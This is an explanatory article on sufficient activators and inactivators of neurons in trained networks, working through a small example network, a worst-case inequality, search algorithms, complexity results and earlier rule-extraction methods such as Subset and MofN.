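# Sufficient Activators of Neurons and Input-Independent Explanations of Neural Network Decisions

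## What a neuron computes and what an explanation can claim

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the outputs of the layer before it into a single number. The neuron is on, or active, if that number is high and off if it is low. A sufficient activator of a neuron is a set of neurons in the preceding layer whose on or off states guarantee that the neuron is on, whatever the states of the other neurons in that layer. Wilhelm, Hahn and Kern-Isberner (2024) introduced the term in *Extraction of Conditional Belief Bases and the System Z Ranking Model*, applying it to small networks that sort inputs into classes. The underlying question is whether one can explain why a neuron turns on without mentioning any particular input.

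Many explanations of single neurons rely on example inputs. A researcher runs a large number of texts or images through the network, collects those that activate the neuron most strongly, and looks for what they share. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bills and colleagues took this approach, using GPT-4 to write short explanations for neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, for instance that a neuron responds to military words. The explanations matched the real behaviour well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for more than 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority. Some neurons respond to several concepts at once, and a collection of examples can easily miss one of them.

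Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give two reasons for studying a network's weights instead of its responses to a set of inputs. The choice of inputs can bias an explanation, and running them all through the network can take a lot of computation. The weights are the same for every input, so a statement that follows from them alone also holds for untested inputs.

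### The arithmetic

The parents of a neuron are the neurons in the preceding layer whose outputs feed it. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number by which the neuron multiplies that parent's output. The neuron adds up the products, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and applies a fixed curve φ, the activation function, to the total:

output = φ(bias + weight₁ × parent₁ + … + weightₙ × parentₙ)

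When a parent's output rises, it raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Training sets the weights and biases from examples with known answers. The explanations discussed here concern trained networks, whose weights and biases no longer change.

Wilhelm, Hahn and Kern-Isberner use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any total z to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. The step function is a cruder choice that jumps from 0 to 1 when the total reaches zero. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the usual training methods need a nonzero slope.

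Another common activation function is ReLU, which outputs the total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is never below 0 but has no upper limit. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) describes ReLU geometrically. The points where a neuron's total is zero form a flat boundary through the space of its inputs, and the neuron outputs 0 everywhere on one side. In the paper's small example, the input (1/8, 1/2) lies on the zero side of one neuron's boundary and on the other side of a second neuron's, so the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1/8.

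Neurons in current language models can be even more complicated. In the gated layers that Avrahamy and colleagues study, a neuron has two sets of incoming weights and computes a sum with each. It applies an activation function to one sum and multiplies the result by the other sum. The output can be negative and has no upper limit, so these neurons need their own definition of "on".

The networks in the 2024 paper are multilayer perceptrons, with an input layer that passes its values on unchanged, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer and to no others. Each output neuron represents a class and gives a separate yes-or-no result for it. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of a network that takes in a patient's data and has one output neuron for each therapy that might suit the patient.

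### Active, inactive, ambiguous

A logistic neuron's output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the analyst has to decide which values, such as 0.84, count as active or inactive. Wilhelm and colleagues do this with a tolerance τ, a number from 0 up to but not including 0.5. A neuron is active if its output is at least 1 − τ, inactive if its output is at most τ, and ambiguous in between. If τ were 0.5, an output of exactly 0.5 would count as both active and inactive. A logistic neuron is always ambiguous at τ = 0, because its output never reaches 0 or 1.

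With τ = 0.3, a neuron is active if its output is at least 0.7 and inactive if its output is at most 0.3. For a logistic neuron, this means a total input of at least about 0.85 or at most about −0.85. With τ = 0.1, the total would have to reach about 2.2 for the neuron to be active. The analyst's choice of τ therefore partly determines whether a neuron counts as active, and so affects every explanation that builds on it. The definition also requires an activation function with lower and upper limits. It applies to other S-shaped functions with different limits if the analyst shifts the thresholds to match, but not to ReLU, which has no upper limit.

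### A network small enough to follow

Wilhelm and colleagues work with one small network throughout their paper. It has three inputs, three hidden neurons and three outputs, no biases, and τ = 0.3. They attach no real task to it. The name N1,2 means layer 1, position 2, and both counts start from 0. Its inputs, like the outputs of its other neurons, lie between 0 and 1. These are the weights from the input layer to the hidden layer:

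| From | to N1,0 | to N1,1 | to N1,2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0,0 | −1.27 | 0.91 | −0.44 |
| N0,1 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| N0,2 | −0.91 | −0.09 | 1.96 |

And these run from the hidden layer to the output layer:

| From | to N2,0 | to N2,1 | to N2,2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1,0 | 1.62 | −0.96 | 1.31 |
| N1,1 | −1.19 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| N1,2 | 0.14 | −1.18 | −0.14 |

Take the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). At τ = 0.3 the first two input neurons are active and the third is inactive. The total at N1,1 uses the middle column of the first table:

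0.91 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.8 − 0.09 × 0.1 = 1.458

The logistic function turns this into 0.811, so N1,1 is active. The other two hidden neurons come out at 0.438 and 0.504. The last column of the second table then gives the total at N2,2:

1.31 × 0.438 + 1.46 × 0.811 − 0.14 × 0.504 ≈ 1.687

The logistic function turns that into 0.844, and the network assigns the input to the class that N2,2 represents. The whole run looks like this:

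| Neuron | Total | Output | State at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1,0 | −0.250 | 0.438 | ambiguous |
| N1,1 | 1.458 | 0.811 | active |
| N1,2 | 0.016 | 0.504 | ambiguous |
| N2,0 | −0.186 | 0.454 | ambiguous |
| N2,1 | −0.082 | 0.479 | ambiguous |
| N2,2 | 1.687 | 0.844 | active |

N2,2 would count as active at any tolerance of 0.156 or more. At τ = 0.1 the same output would be ambiguous.

In one sense this table explains the decision completely, since every number in it follows from the weights and the input. But it covers only that input, so anyone who wants to know the result at (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) has to recalculate it. For a network with millions of neurons, the table would also be too large for anyone to read.

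### Guarantees and their direction

Condition A is sufficient for condition B if A guarantees B, and necessary for B if B cannot hold without A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the examples that being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and that using the key is necessary for opening a locked front door without violence. Using the key may not be sufficient, because the door may also be bolted.

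*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to trained models. A range of inputs is a sufficient but unnecessary cause of a result if putting the input inside the range is enough to produce the result, but inputs outside it may produce the result too. It is necessary but insufficient if the result never occurs outside the range and only sometimes occurs inside it. A sufficient activator need not be necessary, because a quite different set of parents may turn the same neuron on. Chen and colleagues also stress that these claims are about the model, not real-world causes. For example, a guarantee that the neuron for a therapy turns on does not show that the therapy works.

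"If" sentences can also leave unclear which way the dependence runs. The encyclopedia's example is "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar". Perhaps her contributions make seminars good, so her presence is a reason why the seminar was good. Or perhaps she has a knack for picking good seminars, so her presence is only a reason for thinking that it was good. In a network the direction is clear. The program computes each neuron from its parents, so the parents' states are a reason why the neuron is on. An observer who sees that N2,2 is on may also be able to infer something about the hidden layer, but that inference goes in the opposite direction to the computation.

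### One decision or the whole network

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour independently of any specific input. In the paper's local definition, a set of input features is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values from the given input, whatever values the other features take.

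For example, the hidden neuron N1,1 is active for the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). If the first two inputs stay at 0.9 and 0.8 while the third varies from 0 to 1, its output never drops below 0.798. If only the first input is fixed, the output can fall to 0.675, which is below the threshold of 0.7. If only the second is fixed, it can fall to 0.636. The first two values together therefore explain why N1,1 is active in this case, and neither is enough alone, but the explanation is still specific to the values 0.9 and 0.8.

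Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that passes the local test for every possible input. For N1,1, even the third input, with a weight of only −0.09, has to be in the set, because when the first two inputs are 0.5, N1,1 is active if the third is 0 (output 0.703) and ambiguous if it is 1 (output 0.684). The other two inputs are also required, so the explanation is the entire input. Bassan and colleagues note that global sufficient reasons often include nearly all the features.

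Another possible explanation is the set of all inputs that turn the neuron on, which always exists and is both sufficient and necessary. Chen and colleagues point out that for neural networks this set is usually implicit, highly non-linear and hard to interpret. It is therefore usually a poor explanation, because an explanation has to be short enough to use as well as true.

A conditional rule, such as "whenever the first two inputs are active, N1,1 is active", avoids much of this. The rule holds for every input, uses no exact values, and omits the third input. A sufficient activator has this form. It is a stronger claim than an attribution, which scores each input or neuron for its share in an output, because a high score need not guarantee anything. But the rule does not cover every case in which N1,1 is active. At (0.5, 0.5, 0), for example, N1,1 is active although neither of the first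 two inputs is. And for a neuron in the output layer, whose parents are hidden neurons, a rule about parents does not specify which inputs put those parents in the required states.

Describing a neuron by what suffices to activate it is as old as the artificial neuron. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, so "this neuron fires now" is a proposition that logic can relate to propositions about other neurons. In their model, a neuron fires if enough excitatory connections were active a moment earlier and no inhibitory connection was. Suppose it needs two excitatory impulses and can get them from a, b or c. Then it fires if any two of these fire and the inhibitors are silent, so each pair is part of a sufficient condition. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*,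 reads the model this way, and warns that its inhibition is a veto, which a modern negative weight reproduces only if it is large enough. The weight of −0.14 from N1,2 to N2,2 is far too small to do so. McCulloch and Pitts did not regard the formal equivalence as a factual explanation of the nervous system. Wilhelm and colleagues place their work in this line and aim for a logical description of a trained network's main information flow "detached from specific input data". Their neurons give graded outputs instead of McCulloch and Pitts's all-or-none impulses, and the tolerance τ turns these outputs into propositions.

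## The definition of a sufficient activator and how to test for one

Wilhelm and colleagues formally define sufficient activators to cover rules such as "whenever the first two inputs are active, N1,1 is active". For a given tolerance τ, a sufficient activator of a neuron N is a pair (A+, A−) of sets of N's parents. The parents in A+ must be active and those in A− must be inactive. No parent can belong to both sets, and either set can be empty.

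Number the parents from 1 to n, and write yᵢ for the output of parent i, wᵢ for its weight and β for the bias of N. The pair (A+, A−) is a sufficient activator if the following holds:

if yᵢ ≥ 1 − τ for every parent i in A+, and yᵢ ≤ τ for every parent i in A−, then φ(β + w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) ≥ 1 − τ

The sum runs over all the parents. Parents in neither set are open, meaning they can take any value from 0 to 1, in any combination, even one that no input produces.

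A sufficient inactivator (I+, I−) is defined in the same way, except that the output of N must be at most τ. In both definitions, plus and minus refer to the states of the parents, not the signs of their weights. A parent in I+ usually has a negative weight, because an active parent with a negative weight helps to turn N off.

### The worst case

The definition covers infinitely many combinations of outputs, but it is enough to check one. Each parent adds its own separate term to the total, so the lowest possible total comes from setting each parent, independently of the others, to its least helpful permitted value:

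| Parent | Weight | Permitted outputs | Worst output | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in A+ | positive | 1 − τ to 1 | 1 − τ | (1 − τ) × weight |
| in A− | negative | 0 to τ | τ | τ × weight |
| open | positive | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| open | negative | 0 to 1 | 1 | the whole weight |

The table omits two cases because the parent's worst output is the same as if it were open. That output is 0 when a parent with a positive weight has to be inactive, and 1 when a parent with a negative weight has to be active.

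Wilhelm and colleagues prove that (A+, A−) is a sufficient activator exactly when N is active in this worst case. Every other permitted combination gives a total at least as high, and the logistic function never falls as the total rises, so if N is active in the worst case, it is active in all the others. If N is not active there, the worst case is a counterexample. A hidden parent with a logistic output never quite reaches 0 or 1, but a pair that fails this test is still not a sufficient activator, because N is also inactive when the parents' outputs are close enough to those values.

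For N1,1 in the example network, with τ = 0.3, take the pair in which the first two inputs are active and the third is open. The worst case puts the first two at 0.7 and the third, which has a weight of −0.09, at 1:

0.7 × (0.91 + 0.81) − 0.09 = 1.114

The logistic function turns this total into 0.753, which is above 0.7, so the pair is a sufficient activator. If only the first input has to be active, the lowest possible total is 0.547 and the output is 0.633, which is below 0.7. The guaranteed minimum of 0.753 is lower than the 0.798 guaranteed for N1,1 when the first two inputs are fixed at 0.9 and 0.8, because the 0.753 has to hold for every pair of values from 0.7 up.

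### One inequality

A logistic neuron is active when its total is at least ln((1 − τ)/τ), which is about 0.847 at τ = 0.3. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. If every parent is open, the lowest possible total is β − S.

Now add requirements one at a time. If a parent with a positive weight w has to be active, the worst total rises by (1 − τ) × w. If a parent with a negative weight of size w has to be inactive, the amount it can take away falls from w to τ × w, so the worst total again rises by (1 − τ) × w. A parent is therefore worth the size of its weight, whatever the sign. If C is the sum of these sizes over the chosen parents, each one required to be active or inactive according to its sign, the pair is a sufficient activator exactly when

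C ≥ [ln((1 − τ)/τ) − β + S] / (1 − τ)

The right-hand side is a threshold that depends on the neuron and the tolerance but not on the choice of parents. If the threshold is zero or less, the neuron is active whatever values its parents take, and the empty pair is a sufficient activator. If the threshold exceeds the combined size of all the weights, the neuron has no sufficient activator.

For the example network, with β = 0 and τ = 0.3, the inequality gives the same minimal activators as Wilhelm and colleagues list:

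| Neuron | S | Threshold | All weights together | Minimal sufficient activators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,0 | 2.18 | 4.32 | 3.41 | none |
| N1,1 | 0.09 | 1.34 | 1.81 | N0,0 and N0,1 active |
| N1,2 | 0.44 | 1.84 | 2.67 | N0,2 active |
| N2,0 | 1.19 | 2.91 | 2.95 | N1,0 and N1,2 active, N1,1 inactive |
| N2,1 | 2.14 | 4.27 | 3.29 | none |
| N2,2 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.91 | N1,1 active; or N1,0 active and N1,2 inactive |

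"Minimal" means subset-minimal, so nothing can be removed from the pair without losing the guarantee. Adding requirements to a sufficient activator always gives another sufficient activator, as Wilhelm and colleagues also prove, because the longer list applies only in cases the shorter one already covers. For N2,2, each of the three parents can be in A+, in A− or open, which makes 27 possible pairs. Eleven of these are sufficient activators, but the table needs only two because each of the eleven contains at least one of them.

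The first of those two activators requires only that N1,1 be active, because its weight of 1.46 is above the threshold of 1.41. The second requires N1,0 to be active and N1,2 to be inactive, because N1,0 contributes only 1.31 and the inactive N1,2 adds the 0.14 needed to pass the threshold. At the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), N1,1 is active and the other two hidden neurons are ambiguous, so only the first activator applies. It is enough to explain why N2,2 is active. It guarantees that N2,2 outputs at least 0.707, and the actual output is 0.844.

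N2,0 passes by a small margin. Its two larger weights add up to 2.81, so it also needs N1,2, whose weight is only 0.14, to reach 2.91. A parent with very little effect on the output can therefore be a necessary part of the only sufficient activator.

### A neuron that can be active without a sufficient activator

N1,0 has no sufficient activator, yet the input (0, 1, 0) activates it, giving a total of 1.23 and an output of 0.774. This contradicts Wilhelm and colleagues' remark that every neuron that can be activated has a sufficient activator.

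The remark is false because a sufficient activator has to work for every output that counts as active or inactive, including borderline ones. The parent states most favourable to activating N1,0 are an active second input and inactive first and third inputs. The input (0, 1, 0) fits these states easily, but (0.3, 0.7, 0.3) also fits them, and it gives a total of 0.207 and an output of only 0.552. The remark would be true if every parent were always exactly 0 or 1, because the states of all the parents in any case where the neuron was active would then form a sufficient activator.

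N1,0 has no sufficient activator at any tolerance τ. The shortfall is smallest as τ approaches 0.5, where the required total approaches 0 but all three parents together guarantee only about −0.475.

For other neurons, whether a sufficient activator exists depends on the tolerance τ. At τ = 0.1, the threshold for N1,1 is 2.54, which is more than the sum of its weights, so it has no sufficient activator. At τ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.83 and N0,0 alone is sufficient. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore suggest raising τ for a neuron that has neither an activator nor an inactivator, to improve the chance of finding one.

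But a higher tolerance also loosens the conditions on the parents, and this can outweigh the gain. Suppose a neuron has no bias and two parents, with weights of 13 and −8. At τ = 0.3 the first parent is a sufficient activator by itself, since 0.7 × 13 − 8 = 1.1 and the output is 0.750. At τ = 0.4 the first parent can be as low as 0.6, so the total can be −0.2 and the output 0.450. That is below the 0.6 that now counts as active, so the second parent has to be inactive as well.

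### Inactivators

The test for an inactivator uses the highest possible total instead of the lowest. Open parents with positive weights now do the most damage, at 1, and open parents with negative weights contribute nothing, at 0. Let R be the combined size of the positive weights. The chosen parents, with negative weights active and positive weights inactive, form a sufficient inactivator exactly when

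C ≥ [ln((1 − τ)/τ) + β + R] / (1 − τ)

N1,0 has one positive weight, 1.23, so the threshold at τ = 0.3 is 2.97. The absolute values of its three weights sum to 3.41, and no two of them reach 2.97. The only sufficient inactivator therefore has N0,0 and N0,2 active and N0,1 inactive. In the worst case the total is 0.7 × (−1.27 − 0.91) + 0.3 × 1.23 = −1.157, and the output is 0.239, below the limit of 0.3. If N0,1 is unconstrained, it can contribute its full 1.23, and the output can reach 0.427.

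N2,1 also has a single sufficient inactivator, in which N1,0 and N1,2 are active and N1,1 is inactive. These are the same states that activate N2,0, so whenever they occur, the network assigns the input to the class of N2,0 and rules out the class of N2,1.

The other four neurons have no sufficient inactivator. Three of them cannot be inactive because, whatever values their parents take, the output of N1,1 stays above 0.47, that of N1,2 above 0.39 and that of N2,2 above 0.46. The output of the fourth, N2,0, would fall to about 0.23 if N1,1 were close to 1 and the other two parents close to 0, but borderline values of the same parents do not keep it below 0.3.

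### Parents that are only on or off

The idea of adding up weights until the result is certain long predates the term "sufficient activator". *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) extracts both confirming and disconfirming rules from trained networks, a division that resembles the one between activators and inactivators. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes the common aim of such methods as finding sets of incoming links whose weights guarantee that a neuron exceeds its bias, whatever the other links carry. It also notes that, because outputs are never negative, parents with positive weights only ever need to be on and those with negative weights off.

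These methods assumed that every neuron's output is close to 0 or 1, so that a link carries either its whole weight or nothing. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that this held in their networks, which they built from existing rules and then trained. They also reported that networks with random starting configurations violate the assumptions of their method. A tolerance makes the assumption unnecessary, because a parent with an output of 0.5 is treated as ambiguous, and an activator that requires it to be active does not apply.

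The inequality is simpler if the parents can only be 0 or 1. In *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026) prove a version for a single neuron with a step function. Their "global sufficient reason" is a condition that guarantees a given class for every input that meets it, whereas Bassan and colleagues use the term for a set of features. For conditions that fix some inputs at 0 or 1, the test for the neuron being on is C ≥ S − β. This is the earlier inequality with zero tolerance and a required total of 0, where the step function jumps.

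An example in AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a post about a network layer designed so that its weights translate directly into logical rules, shows how much it matters whether a neuron's parents are graded. The neuron in the example has inputs that are 0 or 1, weights of 5, 2 and 2, and a bias of −2.5. It counts as on when its total is positive, so the weights of the inputs that are 1 must add up to more than 2.5. The first input is enough alone, and the other two are enough together, which gives the rule "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃".

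Suppose instead that the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and that τ = 0.3, which makes the threshold 4.78. The first input still passes, but the weights of the other two sum to only 4. If both are 1, the output is 0.818, above the 0.7 now required for the neuron to be active, but if both are 0.7, the output is only 0.574. Half of the rule is therefore lost because active inputs can be below 1, not because the output must reach 0.7.

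All the weights in that layer are positive by design, so S is zero and open parents cannot lower the neuron's input. In an ordinary network, many small negative weights can add up. Towell and Shavlik blamed most of the errors in extracted rules on the combined effect of low-weight links that the rules left out. The worst-case test avoids such false guarantees by counting every negative weight in S, but this can make the threshold very high. If a neuron without a bias has 1,000 parents with weights of −0.01, S is 10 and the threshold at τ = 0.3 is about 15.5. Its other parents would need very large weights to reach that threshold, even though each small weight has little effect on its own.

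Checking one proposed set takes a single pass through the weights, because the definition goes back only one layer. For a whole multilayer ReLU network, the corresponding question is whether a condition on its inputs guarantees the final class. Calautti and colleagues show that this question is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

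### Why the outputs need limits

The worst case exists only because an open parent's output cannot go below 0 or above 1. For S-shaped functions with other limits, a and b, Wilhelm and colleagues replace each output y with (y − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1, and adjust the bias to compensate. A neuron then counts as active if y is at least b − τ and inactive if y is at most a + τ, where τ is less than (b − a)/2.

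The hyperbolic tangent, for example, has outputs between −1 and 1. The worst output of an open parent with a positive weight is then −1 instead of 0, so the parent subtracts the full size of its weight from the sum, as an open parent with a negative weight does at 1. If N1,1 and its inputs used this range, with τ = 0.6 to match 0.3 on the original scale, the threshold would be about 1.60 instead of 1.34. The first two inputs, which total 1.72, would still form a sufficient activator.

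No rescaling can give ReLU an upper limit. Suppose the hidden neurons of the example network used ReLU and still counted as active from 0.7 upwards. With N1,1 at 0.7, the total at N2,2 is at least 1.022 without the contribution from N1,2. N1,2 has a weight of −0.14, so an output of 10 from it would subtract 1.4 from that total, and the output of N2,2 would fall to 0.407. Raising the activation threshold for N1,1 would not help, because a large enough output from N1,2 could still cancel the contribution from N1,1.

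One remedy is to require every parent with a negative weight to be inactive, but this makes explanations long. Another is to use the permitted inputs to calculate each parent's maximum output. If the inputs stay between 0 and 1, N1,2 can never exceed 1.96 + 0.27 = 2.23, so it can lower the input to N2,2 by at most 0.312. N1,1 at 0.7 then guarantees an output of 0.670 at N2,2, which is slightly too low, but N1,1 at 0.8 guarantees 0.702. The analyst also has to choose the level at which a neuron counts as active. If a ReLU neuron counts as active whenever its output is above 0, an active parent might contribute almost nothing, so requiring it to be active does not guarantee that the next neuron is active.

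*Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) uses plain on and off states for ReLU neurons, but its guarantee is about inputs. It looks for regions of the input space in which every input gives the network's output a chosen property. It marks each hidden neuron as on, off or "don't care", and calls such a pattern minimal if changing any one on or off mark to "don't care" loses the guarantee. The "don't care" neurons take whatever values the inputs in the region give them, so their values cannot grow independently of the rest of the layer.

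## Finding minimal sets and counting them

At τ = 0.3, the output neuron N2,2 of the example network has two subset-minimal activators, one with a single member (N1,1 active) and one with two (N1,0 active and N1,2 inactive). Only the first is smallest, meaning that no sufficient activator has fewer members. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, because removing a spare member would leave a smaller sufficient set. But a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. For example, suppose a neuron has one parent with a weight of 10, ten parents with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 10. The first parent is a minimal activator by itself, and so are the other ten together.

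One way to find a subset-minimal set is to start with all the parents in their helpful states (active for a positive weight, inactive for a negative one) and drop parents one at a time, as long as the guarantee still holds. The result depends on the order. For N2,2, which has a threshold of 1.41, dropping N1,1 first leaves N1,0 and N1,2, with weights of 1.31 and 0.14, and both are needed. Dropping N1,0 first leaves N1,1 and N1,2, with weights of 1.46 and 0.14, so N1,2 can also be dropped.

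### Largest weights first

Finding a smallest set is just as easy. The search adds parents in decreasing order of absolute weight, each in its helpful state, until the sum reaches the threshold. For N2,2 it stops after one parent, N1,1, and for N2,0 it needs all three.

This works because the test for a sufficient activator compares one sum with a fixed threshold. No set of k weights has a larger sum than the k largest weights. If that sum falls short of the threshold, every set of k parents does too, so the first k for which it reaches the threshold is the smallest possible number of parents.

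*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves the same result for linear classifiers, which add up a score for each feature and choose a class by whether the total is above zero. Sorting is enough because each feature adds one member to the explanation. The task resembles the knapsack problem of reaching a required total value with the smallest total size, which is NP-hard when items can differ in size.

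In their running example, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the listener likes. It predicts "young" for a listener who likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth. For each feature, the method calculates how far the total would fall if that feature took its worst value. The four results are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and the values for the features in the explanation have to add up to more than 12.26. The first two add up to 12.33, so liking the first station and not the second guarantees the answer "young", whatever the listener thinks of the other two.

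Sufficient activators involve the same arithmetic as these explanations, although they do not start from a particular input. Suppose every parent is only just in its helpful state, at 1 − τ or at τ. Moving a parent from there to its worst value would lower the total by (1 − τ) times the size of its weight, which is the amount that parent contributes to an activator. The neuron's sufficient activators are therefore the explanations of this borderline case. If the borderline case does not activate the neuron, as with N1,0, the neuron has no sufficient activators.

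### Too many to list

A neuron with a bias of −6 and 20 parents, each with a weight of 1, has a threshold of 9.78 at τ = 0.3, so it needs at least ten active parents. Its minimal activators are therefore all the sets of 10 parents, of which there are 184,756. By Sperner's theorem, which limits the size of a family of sets in which none contains another, no neuron with 20 parents can have more. A neuron that needs any 20 of its 40 equally weighted parents to be active has about 138 billion minimal activators.

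In logic, an implicant of a true-or-false function is a set of fixed values for some of its variables that makes the function true whatever the other variables are. It is a prime implicant if none of the fixed values can be dropped. A threshold function is true when a weighted sum of its variables reaches a threshold. If a neuron's parents are always exactly 0 or 1, the neuron computes a threshold function, and its minimal sufficient activators are the prime implicants of that function. With a tolerance, they are still the prime implicants of a threshold function, where each variable is true when a parent is in its helpful state and the threshold depends on τ.

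Wilhelm and colleagues find activators by testing every pair (A+, A−) in which A+ contains only parents with positive weights and A− only parents with negative weights, which for 20 parents means about a million tests. They then join all of a neuron's minimal activators with "or" to make one rule, and they point out that this gives far fewer rules than an approach with one rule for each connection. But a single rule can be very long. For the neuron with 20 equal weights, the rule would have 184,756 alternatives, each naming ten parents, although the same condition can be written as "at least 10 of these 20 parents are active."

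Marques-Silva and colleagues give a faster way to list minimal sets. Their search goes through the features from the largest contribution to the smallest, branching at each one between taking it and skipping it. A branch ends as soon as the sum passes the threshold, and is abandoned if taking all the remaining features would not be enough. For N2,2, taking N1,1 gives the first activator immediately. If the search skips N1,1, the other two weights add up to 1.45, which is enough, so it continues and finds the second activator. Skipping either of those two leaves too little, so the search ends.

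Every set found this way is subset-minimal. The last member added is the smallest, and the sum was too low without it, so removing any larger member would also make the sum too low. Since the search never enters a branch without a solution, it has polynomial delay, meaning the time between answers grows only polynomially with the number of features.

To test the method, Marques-Silva and colleagues trained a classifier on each of 37 datasets and asked for up to a million explanations of each of 94,174 predictions. The method found about 29,000 explanations per prediction on average and never took more than 12 seconds on a prediction. An earlier method converts the classifier into a decision diagram first, which it could do for only 9 of the 37 classifiers within the two-hour time limit and the memory limit.

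Even with polynomial delay, listing every minimal activator can take too long because there can be too many of them. If a neuron has 60 equal weights and any 30 of them suffice, listing its minimal activators at a rate of a million every 12 seconds would take about 45,000 years. An analyst can always find one smallest activator, or the first thousand minimal ones, but often not the complete list.

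### One neuron compared with a network

The search is easy because a sufficient activator goes back only one layer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines the search without that restriction, comparing single neurons, decision trees and multilayer ReLU networks, all with inputs of 0 or 1 and a yes-or-no output. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of feature values from a given input that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take.

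| Question | Single neuron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get the answer "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Unless P = NP, no entry ending in "complete" has a polynomial-time algorithm. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an instant solver for NP problems were available, and most theorists believe it is larger than NP. It appears in the table because, for a network, the second question has one condition nested inside another: does a small set exist such that every way of filling in the other features gives the same answer?

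For a single neuron, each open parent has one worst value that does not depend on the others, so there is no need to search over combinations of their values. In a network, an input can raise one hidden neuron and lower another, so its worst value depends on the rest of the input. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU networks with a small, fixed number of layers can reproduce any logical formula, which makes questions about these networks as hard as the corresponding questions in logic. The 2024 paper *Local vs. Global Interpretability* applies the same kind of analysis to global explanations of trees, linear models and neural networks.

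Counting is hard even for a single neuron, because it amounts to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem. Counting sufficient activators is a problem of the same type, since it means counting the sets of weights that reach a threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that, for a single neuron, an efficient algorithm can closely approximate the count they study, and that computing it exactly is feasible if the weights are small whole numbers.

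These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. Barceló and colleagues also do not present computational complexity as the right definition of interpretability. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder for a decision tree than for a single neuron, even though people usually consider trees easy to understand.

### The same search in the 1990s

Researchers trying to turn trained networks into rules faced the problem of too many sets more than thirty years ago. *Translating neural networks into rule-based expert systems* (Fu, 1991) presented Knowledgetron, which converts a network trained for classification into if-then rules. The KT algorithm, which Fu described in the same year, works on single-layer and multilayer networks, and Fu tested it successfully on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

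Towell and Shavlik group Fu's search with a similar 1988 search by Saito and Nakano and call the general approach Subset. A simple version looks for single links that are enough to turn a neuron on, then pairs, then larger sets, and finally deletes every rule that a shorter one makes unnecessary. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional link, so every practical version needs a shortcut. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output neurons.

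Long lists can also hide a simple pattern. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a neuron has equal positive weights from B, C and D and a negative weight of the same size from E. The neuron is on if at least three of "B", "C", "D" and "not E" hold, but Subset expresses this as four separate rules. Towell and Shavlik therefore designed an algorithm, MofN, that looks directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

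MofN first groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. It then removes any group that it calculates can't affect the neuron's state, or that doesn't affect it on any training example. Finally, it retrains only the biases to compensate for these changes and writes what is left as rules. For example, suppose a neuron has three links with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. The four small weights can never change the result, so the rule becomes "two of these three".

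Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Half of the 106 sequences, each 57 nucleotides long, contained a promoter. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that cells keep and the parts they cut out, in 1,000 longer sequences.

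The MofN rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for the Subset rules. Subset produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. MofN described a promoter network with about 3,000 links in nine rules, although several were weighted sums that are not easy to read. On new sequences, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks, while the Subset rules were significantly worse.

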